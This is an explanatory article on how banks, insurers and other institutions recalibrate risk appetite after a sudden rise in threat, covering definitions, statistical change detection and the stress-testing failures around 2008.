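# How institutions recalibrate risk appetite after an abrupt shift in threat level

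## What risk appetite is and what it means to recalibrate it

Risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk that an organisation is willing to take to reach its goals. A bank sets its risk appetite when it decides how much capital it would risk in a bad year, and an insurer does so when it decides how many houses to cover on one stretch of coast. These decisions depend on an assumption about the threat level, which is how likely and how severe harm from a given source is before the organisation's own defences are counted. When the threat level jumps, the same decision exposes the organisation to more risk than it agreed to take. Banks faced this problem in 2008, aviation authorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies and their insurers when ransomware spread, and banks and insurers again in 2026, when AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks. Recalibrating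 means revising the appetite, and the bounds and controls that follow from it, after the threat level has changed.

### Capacity, appetite, limits, tolerance and profile

Hillson (2012), in *How much risk is too much risk*, complained that risk appetite had no accepted definition and that people confused it with related terms. For banks, the usual reference is *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the large economies. The Board had found in 2011 that few institutions had a framework they could act on and measure.

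*Risk capacity* is the maximum level of risk an institution can assume with its present resources before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements, exceeds what its technology and expertise can handle, or fails in its obligations to depositors, policyholders and others. *Risk appetite* is the total level and types of risk the institution chooses to take on within that maximum to carry out its business plan. *Risk limits* divide the appetite into quantities for business lines, legal entities and particular kinds of risk. The *risk profile* is the institution's actual exposure at a given time, measured both before and after accounting for its safeguards. A sound institution keeps its profile within its appetite and its appetite within its capacity. Because capacity depends on present resources, a large loss reduces it and can make a previously prudent appetite reckless within a day.

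Risk terms have different meanings outside banking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general vocabulary of risk, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. ISO defines appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". This definition does not cap appetite at capacity, and the vocabulary has no entry for capacity or limit. ISO does define *tolerance*, a term the Financial Stability Board omits for simplicity, as the readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment.

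Corporate usage of "tolerance" differs again. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), written for COSO, a body sponsored by American accounting and auditing associations, defines it as the variation a company will accept around an objective. In one of its examples, a health service aims to treat every emergency patient within two hours but accepts that 5% of the time patients whose lives are not in danger may wait up to four. In another, a maker of wood products aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but allows 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10%. *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu, 2019) points out that the Institute of Risk Management has instead used tolerance to mean what an organisation can afford to lose. This is close to capacity, so a director who hears that the company is "within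 tolerance" ought to ask whether that means within its normal operating range or within the losses it could survive. COSO's sense is more useful for following a threat over time because it makes tolerance a measurable limit on one particular risk, such as the longest acceptable outage of a payment system.

Risk appetite can combine an amount of money with a probability. Rittenberg and Martens describe a financial institution that sets its economic capital, the amount it needs to stay solvent, at 6% of its assets. A cautious board wants to be 99.9% confident of staying above that level, while a bolder board accepts 95% confidence for the same level, which makes a shortfall fifty times as likely.

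### Threat, estimate and willingness

A bank may suddenly lend less because risks have increased, because it has discovered that they were always higher than it thought, or because it has become less willing to take them. These causes look much the same from outside. According to the Bank of England paper *Measuring investors' risk appetite*, investors' willingness to bear risk in financial markets depends on both how much they dislike uncertainty and how much uncertainty there is. In this sense, risk appetite falls whenever the outlook becomes less certain, even if investors dislike uncertainty no more than before. A board's written risk appetite, by contrast, stays the same until the board rewrites it.

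Outsiders struggle to tell these cases apart because neither the risk nor market participants' appetite for it can be directly observed (Bundesbank, 2005). Surveys help somewhat. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) combined repeated surveys of an Italian bank's clients with records of their portfolios, and found that the clients became substantially more averse to risk after the 2008 crisis. The study tested whether changes in wealth, expected income, perceived probabilities or emotion explained the shift. The data contradicted the wealth and income explanations and pointed to fear as a possible mechanism. Boards have procedures that households lack, but directors see the same news and may also be affected by fear.

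The right response depends on which of these has changed. If the threat has risen, more protection is an obvious answer. If only the estimate has risen, the organisation has been carrying more risk than it agreed to for some time, and it needs to find out why it underestimated that risk. If only its willingness to take risk has fallen, a tighter limit may still be reasonable, but the danger has not grown, and the limit may well loosen again once people are less anxious.

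### From 1% to 4%

Suppose a firm accepts a 1% chance each year of a loss above 20 million. Its current risk is at that level because there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that could cause such a loss, and its controls stop nine in ten such attacks. If attackers become more numerous and the chance of an attack rises to 40%, the firm's risk rises to 4% even though nothing inside the firm has changed.

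| Position | Attacks the controls must stop | Chance of the loss in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 9 in 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| After the jump, firm does nothing | 9 in 10 | 4% | 33.5% |
| After the jump, firm restores 1% | 39 in 40 | 1% | 9.6% |
| After the jump, firm tightens to 0.5% | 79 in 80 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

(The last column treats the years as independent.)

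To bring its annual chance of losing at least 20 million back from 4% to 1%, the firm must cut the share of attacks that get through from one in ten to one in forty. On average, a 4% chance of such a loss costs at least 800,000 a year and a 1% chance at least 200,000, so the reduction saves roughly 600,000 a year or more. Going further, to 0.5%, saves only about another 100,000 a year. A board that goes that far needs another reason, for instance that it distrusts the new 4% estimate and wants a margin, or that one such loss would now use up most of its capacity.

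Besides stronger controls, ISO's list of treatments includes abandoning the activity, reducing the consequences (good backups might keep the loss below 20 million), and sharing the risk through insurance. Recalibration can also mean accepting more risk, since the board may decide that controls cost too much and explicitly raise its limit to 4%. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that staked its existence on developing a new military vehicle. Its board had debated the decision at length and investors knew the nature of the risk, but the share price fell to historic lows before the project succeeded.

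Doing nothing also leaves the firm at 4%, but nobody has agreed to it. ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and this inaction is neither informed nor a decision. The firm now runs four times its former risk while its documents still give the old figure. It is unlikely to discover the mismatch from its losses soon, because there is a 96% chance that the first year after the jump will pass without such a loss.

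For this reason Rittenberg and Martens insist that a board cannot set its risk appetite once and leave it alone. COSO's *Risk Appetite*, a page introducing guidance from the same two writers, calls for an appetite flexible enough to adapt to changing conditions. But a board can misuse that flexibility by raising its limit to match a risk profile that has drifted upwards and describing the change as adaptation.

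### Three lags and how to date them

Economists have long studied the timing of such responses in managing booms and slumps. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the delay in any corrective policy into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He used this division to defend automatic rules. When incomes fall, tax receipts fall with them whether or not any official has noticed the slump, so the recognition lag disappears. A trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance that obliges an institution to act, relies on the same idea. Friedman accepted that good forecasting could make the recognition lag negative, but he thought forecasters' record gave little hope of this. He also warned that a remedy whose effects come late enough may add a disturbance of its own after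 the recovery has begun, and a risk limit that starts to constrain an institution after the threat has passed has the same defect.

For threats, the *recognition lag* is the time between a change in the threat level and the institution's acceptance that it has changed. Its end is easier to date than its start, using the first board minute, risk register entry or public statement that treats the new level as real. The start usually has to be dated from outside evidence, such as counts of attacks across many firms or the release date of a new tool. The *decision lag* runs from that acceptance to the adoption of a new rule or limit, and can be dated well from minutes and published rules. The quality of these records matters, and the Financial Stability Board advises supervisors to check board minutes for signs that directors did more than rubber-stamp a proposal from management.

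The *implementation lag* runs from adoption until the rule works in practice. People often mistake the compliance deadline for its end, but ISO's vocabulary notes that controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". If there has been an audit or a test attack, its date is a better end point.

American economic activity peaked in December 2007, but the committee that dates recessions did not settle on that month until a conference call on 28 November 2008. It announced the date three days later in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008). The recognition lag was roughly a year, but not all of it should be counted as slowness. The committee keeps a historical chronology and does not issue warnings. It also defines a recession as a decline that lasts more than a few months, so no committee using that definition could have recognised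 one in its first weeks. Any institution that waits to see whether a change persists builds a minimum lag into its own procedure.

*Fading* is the later loosening of limits as memory of the event weakens, without evidence that the threat has fallen. It may begin with a raised limit, a waiver, a cut in the security budget, or a run of breaches that nobody pursues. Such evidence is hard to judge because years without a loss may mean that the threat has gone or that the controls are working, and it is impossible to tell which from a record of losses alone.

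### Timely compared with what

Whether an adjustment was timely depends on which event the delay is measured from. Suppose the threat to the firm above jumps in January, a government agency publishes a warning in July, the firm loses 25 million the following March, and its board adopts a tighter limit in May. The board acted sixteen months after the jump, ten months after the warning and two months after the loss, and the firm will probably cite the two-month figure in its annual report.

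Time from the change in threat measures exposure. Over those sixteen months, the firm ran about a 5.3% chance of the large loss, while its stated appetite implied 1.3%. This is the right measure of harm but a harsh way to judge conduct, since people may have had no way to know that the threat had changed. Time from the first public warning is fairer to them. Time from the first large loss makes almost everyone look better than they should, and it can't be measured for an organisation that has not yet had such a loss.

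Warnings are also hard to date. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898 and the equivalent for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but concedes that some people would point to earlier clues. People can honestly disagree about even a credible warning. After experiments on rats in 1911, British factory inspectors thought the evidence on asbestos strong enough to press for exhaust ventilation, but official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify going further. Insurance companies in the United States and Canada had meanwhile seen enough proof, according to European Environment Agency researchers. Hindsight makes this benchmark too strict, because historians remember the warnings that came true, while an institution in 1911 had to pick them out from all the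 others.

### The case against the concept

Marshall and colleagues think the term "risk appetite" does harm. They argue that people have appetites for rewards, and that risk is only what threatens a reward or what people must accept to get it. Pairing the two words is a category error, and it can mislead in practice. A manager who can earn the same reward at a lower or a higher risk would normally choose the lower, unless an instruction to show more appetite for risk has confused them.

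They sort their remaining objections under the headings Albert Hirschman used to classify arguments against social reform. *Futility* is the charge that a risk appetite cannot work, because the risks a firm anticipates are always a subset of those it runs, and managers can adjust the estimates until they fit the limit. *Perversity* is the charge that a limit can encourage the behaviour it forbids, as ambitious people who resent it take risks out of sight or test how far they can go. *Jeopardy* is the worry that a discredited measure will discredit better tools too. Here they draw on Michael Power, who blamed an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite for the failure of risk management in the financial crisis and thought it ignored the connections between risks.

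Their chief example is HBOS, a British bank whose sales of financial products grew rapidly in the early 2000s. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, reported that the growth was unsustainable and lost his job. The case is damning about the bank, but its managers received a warning and rejected it, so a better metaphor would probably not have saved them. The paper does not compare firms that write down their risk appetite with firms that do not, and much of the perversity argument rests on a disputed claim that manipulative and narcissistic personalities are becoming more common in large companies. Marshall and colleagues still recommend that firms keep risk appetite and develop it as a way to influence behaviour.

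The best defence of the concept is modest. The Financial Stability Board says measurable limits can keep an institution from "unknowingly exceeding its risk capacity as market conditions change". Rittenberg and Martens add that a company without a stated appetite is trusting everyone to understand vague remarks in the same way. The firm that wrote down 1% can compare the 4% with that figure, whereas a firm that had only ever called itself prudent could keep describing itself that way.

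The reply holds only if someone keeps the estimate of current risk up to date. GARP (2025), the professional association of risk managers, illustrates the idea with an invented dashboard of staff turnover that has a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 5%, where a breach in 2020 is easy to see. A firm can measure turnover by counting the people who leave, but it has to estimate a 1% chance of a rare loss, and it has to update that estimate. One way is a stress test, which works out an institution's losses and remaining capital under a specified severe scenario. If the firm carries last year's estimate forward instead, its reports will show it comfortably within appetite at 4%.

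## How long it takes to recognise that a threat has changed

A firm that keeps its estimate up to date can still recognise a change in threat years late, because serious events are rare and each year brings little evidence about how often they happen. Statisticians can calculate how long the delay would last for someone who made no mistakes, which gives a standard of timeliness that doesn't depend on hindsight.

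### Averaging over a long record

Banks estimate the frequency of rare losses partly by Bayesian inference, which starts from an initial belief and revises it as observations arrive. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) recommends the technique for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. In a simple version, the institution treats events as independent, with a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and describes its uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, fix the curve, and they work like a count of past events and a count of years watched. After *t* more years and *n* more events, the estimated rate is

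(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*).

Suppose an institution has had four serious attacks in forty years and estimates the annual rate by averaging over its whole record. Its estimate is 4/40, or 0.1 a year. If the true rate then jumps to one a year and an attack happens every year, the estimate is 6/42, or 0.14, after two years and 14/50, or 0.28, after ten. It takes 32 years to reach 0.5, half the true rate.

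The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes a rate that never changes, so it treats the forty years before the jump as evidence about the years after it. Just before the jump, the model gives a probability of about three in a million that the rate is above 0.5. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) notes that the uncertainty in its Bayesian method for banks shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. This is desirable while the hazard is stable, but after a jump it makes the institution with the longest record the slowest to correct its estimate.

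An institution can recognise a change sooner by giving its past record less weight. If it counts its forty years as only four (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 4), two attacks in two years raise the estimate to 0.4, and at that pace it passes 0.5 in a little over three years. But even if the threat had not changed, a single attack in the first year would raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.28, compared with 0.12 using the full record. Relying on a short record can also lead people to underestimate a threat. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses research finding that people who judge by a handful of similar past experiences tend to underweight rare events. At 0.1 attacks a year, there is a 61% chance of no attacks in any given five years.

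### Watching for a jump

It works better to ask directly whether the rate has changed. Two or more attacks in two years would have a one-in-57 chance of happening at the old rate. But even if the threat never changed, there would be about a 30% chance of this happening at least once in twenty successive two-year periods.

Exactly two attacks in two years are 16.5 times as likely at a rate of one a year as at 0.1 a year. The probability that the rate has jumped also depends on how plausible a jump seemed beforehand. A director who had put the chance of a jump at 2% should now put it at 25%, and one who had put it at 10% should now put it at 65%. Directors can therefore reason correctly from the same attacks and disagree about whether the threat has probably changed.

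The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method turns such ratios into a running score. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, trace the method to the statistician E. S. Page. For a jump from 0.1 to 1 attacks a year, each attack adds 2.3 to the score (the natural logarithm of 10) and each year subtracts 0.9 (the difference between the rates). The score never falls below zero. On average, it loses 0.67 a year before the jump, so it stays near zero, and gains 1.4 a year afterwards. The institution raises the alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

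A lower threshold detects a change sooner but is more likely to raise a false alarm. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average shifts after the 500th observation by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. A threshold of 2 catches the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would be quicker, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112. How long detection takes in calendar time depends on how fast the data arrive. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 observations take two months if they arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second.

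Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed how good such a rule can be. Let γ be the average time between false alarms that the institution will accept, and *D* the average information that each year after the change supplies for telling the new rate from the old one. The shortest achievable delay, averaged over the worst case, is then roughly

ln(γ) / *D*.

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a Poisson process whose rate goes from *r* to *s*, it equals *s* ln(*s*/*r*) − (*s* − *r*) a year. For the jump from 0.1 to 1, this is the 1.4 by which the score climbs each year. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he proved CUSUM attains this delay in the limit where γ grows without bound. No other rule could do much better in that limit, so an institution that wants to know sooner has to find more evidence or accept more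 false alarms.

With γ at 100 years, the formula gives 3.3 years for the jump from 0.1 to 1. A doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 119 years to detect, because each year adds only 0.039 units of information. An insurer that pools many policyholders and whose claims rise from ten to twenty a year needs 1.2 years to detect the change.

The figure of 119 years cannot be right, because an institution that raised an alarm at random about once a century would also have 100 years between false alarms and would notice the doubling after 100 years on average. The formula is an approximation for very rare false alarms, and 100 years at the old rate contain only ten attacks. Its result also depends on the unit of time, and doing the same calculation in months changes the 3.3 years to 5.1. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves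 that Lorden's result fails when the change is small relative to the accepted time between false alarms. The paper's replacement formulas give about 24 years for the doubling, as does an exact solution of the CUSUM rule.

| Who is counting | Events a year, before and after | Lorden's formula | Closer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution | 0.1 to 1 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| One institution | 0.1 to 0.2 | 119 years | 24 years |
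| Ten institutions together | 1 to 2 | 12 years | 6.3 years |
| An insurer covering a hundred | 10 to 20 | 1.2 years | 1.15 years |

(Every row allows one false alarm a century. The closer figures in the first two rows solve the rule exactly; those in the last two follow from the tables in Bourke (2021), *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*.)

For the tenfold jump, the exact rule is simple enough for a board paper. It is to raise the alarm when two attacks fall within thirteen months of each other, or three within about three and a half years. This rule takes 2.4 years on average to detect the jump, whereas the long-run average was still less than half the true rate after 30 years. No such rule detects a doubling quickly. Detection takes 24 years, which is longer than most directors serve on a board, and the institution could be in breach of its risk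 appetite for that whole period without anyone having been careless.

Real threats meet the remaining conditions only loosely. The institution must choose in advance how large a rise to look for. In Bourke's design, the user specifies the smallest rate they would find unacceptable, which is in effect a risk tolerance. The method also treats events as independent, but attacks often come in waves, for instance when many criminals exploit the same software flaw. Bourke tested a CUSUM chart that should give one false alarm in every 100 events. When the gaps between events were more irregular than the Poisson model allows, with many short gaps and a few very long ones, the chart gave one in every 20.

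### Getting evidence faster

The most obvious remedy is for institutions to pool their data. In the table, the delay in recognising a doubling falls from 24 years for one institution to about six for ten and just over one for a hundred. An insurer has pooled data in its claims file. Banks buy pooled data from vendors or build it in consortia, and *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* suggests that regulators should ideally calculate the industry's risk profile and give it to every bank.

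Pooled data help only when the threat rises for most members of the pool at once. If the rate doubles for one institution in a hundred, the pooled count goes from 10 a year to 10.1, which is too small a change to notice. External loss data also typically cover only losses above a million dollars, according to *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, so an increase in small losses or failed attacks would not appear in them.

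Those failed attacks also provide evidence that the threat has changed. In the earlier example, a firm's yearly chance of a large loss rose from 1% to 4% when attacks became four times as likely. If the firm reacts only to losses, it will wait 25 years on average for the first one. If it also counts the attacks that its controls stopped, and still accepts one false alarm a century, it will recognise the change in about eight years. The gain depends on consistent counting, because a firm that improves its monitoring will record more blocked attacks even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

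Counting attacks does not reveal a change in threat if attackers become more skilled but not more numerous. Suppose the chance of an attack each year stays at 10%, but the controls now stop only six in ten attacks instead of nine. The annual chance of a loss rises from 1% to 4%. The firm can detect this change by hiring people to attack it. Of twenty independent attempts, about two would succeed at the old skill level and about eight at the new one. If the firm treats six or more successes as an alarm, a single exercise has an 87% chance of detecting the change and a 1.1% chance of giving a false alarm. An annual exercise would therefore give a false alarm about once in 88 years and usually reveal the change within twelve months.

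A firm that runs its own tests can recognise a change much faster than any record of real events allows, because it decides how many observations to make. Tests of AI models' hacking abilities rely on the same reasoning. But a test measures what an attacker could achieve and gives little information about how many attackers will try. It may also underestimate what they could achieve, because testers may lack real attackers' tools or patience.

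### Learning from one event, or none

An institution can estimate the yearly rate of an event as (*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*), where *n* is the number of events in *t* years. If the event has never happened, the estimate depends on the values the institution chose for *a* and *b* at the outset. After forty years without an event, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give a rate of 0.025 a year, while *a* = 0.5 gives half that. More sophisticated statistics cannot remove the difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can learn the total probability of outcomes missing from a sample, to within a given percentage, without further assumptions about the distribution. The forecaster has to base those assumptions on knowledge from elsewhere.

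Organisations routinely learn from very few events, and *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they do it. One is to examine each event in more detail. Investigators of a single crash can study hundreds of decisions, treating each as a separate observation, and can collect the conflicting interpretations of pilots, mechanics and managers. The other is to simulate experience by studying near misses or hypothetical events.

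March and colleagues also noticed that organisations concentrate on critical incidents, which may be critical because they alter the course of history, change what people believe, or make powerful symbols. Only the second reason has much to do with information. An organisation that learns from symbols can firmly agree on the wrong lesson, and the paper treats shared interpretation and correct interpretation as competing goals. Its evidence consists of examples, so it cannot show how often studying incidents in more depth leads to the right conclusion.

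Near misses show the difficulty. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which Georgetown University quotes, covers occurrences short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". After a near collision, one manager can conclude that collisions are close at hand and another that the safeguards work, and both readings fit the facts. In the firm above, a blocked attack is evidence both that attackers are active and that the controls held.

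Accidents have become too rare to teach airlines much. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, put the risk on American commercial flights at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. They found that airlines improved their safety after accidents, whether their own or other airlines'. Near misses led to changes only where the signs of serious risk were obvious, as The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reported. Madsen thought that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, but worried that those "considered benign might be slipping through the cracks". These near misses are the most likely to reveal a new danger, because a danger that everyone already recognises does not look benign.

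Staff also have to report near misses. A London School of Economics review of Macrae's book *Close Calls* credits aviation with rules that make it easier to report errors in a field sensitive to misconduct. Without such rules, staff may report fewer near misses because they are afraid, and an institution could mistake the drop for improved safety.

### The price of a false alarm

All the figures above assume one false alarm a century. A board can choose a different rate, but the delay changes less than proportionally because it grows with the logarithm of γ. By Bourke's tables, the insurer notices a doubling of claims in about seven and a half months if it accepts a false alarm every ten years, and in about fourteen months if it accepts one every hundred years.

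For the firm that counts attacks, each year of delay in recognising a real jump in the threat costs 600,000 in excess risk. A rule that triggers after roughly three attacks in five years gives one false alarm a century and takes 8.3 years to recognise the change. A looser rule that triggers after any two attacks within four and a half years takes 5.5 years, but gives a false alarm every 37 years. The looser rule avoids almost three years of excess risk, which saves about 1.7 million for each real jump. If the firm expects one real jump a century, the looser rule costs less overall as long as a false alarm costs less than about a million.

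The cost of a sensitive alarm depends on what the firm does when it sounds. An unnecessary new security system might cost several million. Commissioning twenty test attacks to check whether the alarm is genuine would normally cost far less, so a firm that responds this way can afford a sensitive alarm. False alarms also take up attention and make people slower to believe later ones, and officials who sifted warnings of terrorism before September 2001 had to deal with a great many.

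*Optimal Time to Change Premiums* derives the best moment for an insurer to conclude that its claims have become more frequent and larger, given how likely such a change is and how much delay costs. If changes are unlikely and delay costs little, the best moment always falls on a day when a claim arrives. Otherwise it can fall on a day without a claim, because the passing of time alone makes it more likely that the change has already happened.

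## Re-estimating the possible loss: bank stress tests and the 2008 crisis

Once an institution accepts that a threat has grown, it has to estimate how much it could now lose. Banks and their supervisors do this with stress tests, which calculate how much capital a bank would have left after a disaster, without estimating how likely the disaster is. Banks and regulators ran many such tests before 2008, and the results stayed reassuring almost until the losses arrived.

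### How a stress test works

Capital is the shareholders' stake in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A stress test starts with a scenario, a path for the economy over two or more years described by a few variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. A loss model estimates the losses on each kind of loan in that scenario. The tester subtracts these losses from the bank's capital, adds the income the bank would still earn, subtracts any extra reserves it would need against later losses, and compares the result with a minimum. If the result is below the minimum, the bank has to raise the difference now as a buffer.

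A hypothetical bank has 100 billion of loans and 7 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, also come to 100 billion, so its capital ratio is 7%. The loss rates below fall within the ranges that American supervisors gave banks in 2009, which the Federal Reserve published in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The other figures are invented, and the example ignores tax and dividends.

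| Billions, over two years | Expected recession | Severe recession |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on 60 of mortgages | 3.3 (5.5%) | 4.8 (8%) |
| Losses on 30 of commercial property loans | 1.8 (6%) | 3.0 (10%) |
| Losses on 10 of credit card debt | 1.5 (15%) | 1.9 (19%) |
| Total losses | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Income before losses | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Extra reserves | 0 | 0.5 |
| Capital left from the original 7.0 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
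| Buffer needed to finish at 4% | none | 2.2 |

In the severe recession, the bank loses more than its entire capital, but two years of income cover about half of the loss. It survives with a capital ratio of 1.8% and needs another 2.2 billion to finish at 4%, the minimum American supervisors used in 2009.

The answer depends heavily on the loss rates. If the bank had used a run of calm years to estimate its mortgage losses at 2% instead of 8%, its total losses would have fallen to 6.1 billion. It would have ended the same severe recession with a ratio of 5.4% and needed no buffer.

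### The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

American regulators made this mistake with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in home loans by mid-2008. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the rule. From 2002, each company had to show every quarter that it had enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions, plus 30% for management failures. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists put the risk of insolvency for a company that met this standard at "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the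 Treasury eventually paid in $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO, their regulator, had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Even given the actual path of house prices and interest rates, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Borrowers' behaviour had changed. In the data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%, and by the end of 2008 they were sixteen times as likely.

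The researchers then ran OFHEO's stress test with three versions of the model. The first was the one OFHEO had published. They re-estimated the other two every quarter on the latest seven years of data, and to one of these they also added local unemployment, county house prices, credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income. The table gives estimated losses in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the mortgages outstanding. The legal minimum for capital against these guarantees was 45 basis points.

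| Model | Estimated loss, third quarter of 2008 | First above 45, with OFHEO's house prices | First above 45, with the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 51 | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated each quarter | 170 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 370 | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

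Re-estimating the model would have revealed the shortfall three quarters sooner, and adding the new variables would have revealed it two quarters earlier still. Unemployment and county house prices accounted for most of the additional improvement, while credit scores and documentation made little difference to the forecasts.

The last column needs more caution, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. OFHEO took its scenario from the states around Texas between 1984 and 1993, where prices fell 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% nationally after 2006. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for missing the size of the fall, since the credit rating agencies missed it too, and they note that a scenario severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it saved. But they criticise the scenario's timing, because prices in it rose by 2% over the first ten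 quarters, when new loans are becoming more likely to default.

Even the best version of the test would have shown no problem until the housing market turned. It covered only the loans that the companies already held, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had advised OFHEO against including future business because any assumption about it would be speculative. Without future business, the estimated loss stayed low for years and then rose sharply. A regulator who enforced a capital requirement based on the test would have had to demand a great deal of capital just as the market fell, and the companies might have responded by cutting back on lending, which would have deepened the crisis.

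OFHEO left the model alone mostly for legal and political reasons. The 1992 law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any important change meant another round of public notice and comment. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. In OFHEO's 2005 budget, Congress barred the agency from spending the money until its director was replaced. Although nobody loosened the standard in these years, the two companies gradually took on more risk than it was meant to allow because OFHEO did not update its estimate of their losses.

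### Why banks' own tests were mild

Banks were free to update their internal models but did no better. In February 2009 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, told a conference of stress testers that 2008 might be remembered as the year stress testing failed. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) gave three explanations.

The first was "disaster myopia", the tendency to discount rare events as they recede into the past. Banks' models made it worse because they were estimated from large amounts of recent data, and the decade to 2007 had been unusually calm. British economic growth had fluctuated about four times as much over the previous century and a half. British banks had to test themselves against a recession of the kind that comes once in 25 years. Judged only by the 25 years before 2007, that meant a 1.4% fall in output, but the long-run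 average for such a recession was 3.8%. A bank therefore needs the long record to choose a severe scenario, even if it relies on recent data to judge whether conditions have changed.

Haldane also blamed the connections between banks, which no single bank could see. When he assumed that other banks were in trouble at the same time, his typical estimate of a British bank's risk rose by about 40%.

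Haldane's third explanation was that nobody inside a bank gained from a test that showed severe losses. At a seminar before the crisis, officials asked bankers why their scenarios were so modest, and one replied that there was no incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, the banker said, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is a single remark, recalled by an official arguing a case, but governments did later rescue banks. Haldane added that when supervisors asked banks to run a scenario resembling the crisis then under way, some said it would take months. He concluded that banks had been using the tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk.

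He wanted the authorities to set severe common scenarios, work out how trouble would spread between banks, and make sure that the results were published and reached banks' risk committees. Twelve days after the speech, American supervisors began a test that did much of this, although it did not model how trouble would spread between banks.

### Nineteen banks in ten weeks

In early 2009 investors did not know how large American banks' losses would be, which made it hard for even sound banks to raise money. The stress test covered the 19 bank groups with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists worked on it. The banks submitted their own estimates first, and supervisors then corrected them using loan data, comparisons between banks and their own models.

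Each bank had to work through two scenarios, which the Federal Reserve set out in a design paper on 24 April.

| | Expected, 2009 | Expected, 2010 | Severe, 2009 | Severe, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The expected path was an average of private forecasts. Based on those forecasters' past errors, supervisors estimated about a 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the severe path. They acknowledged that the severe path was not a worst case, and the economy worsened while they were still working on the tests. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the severe path's figure for that year, but the 2010 average of 9.6% was below the severe path's 2010 figure.

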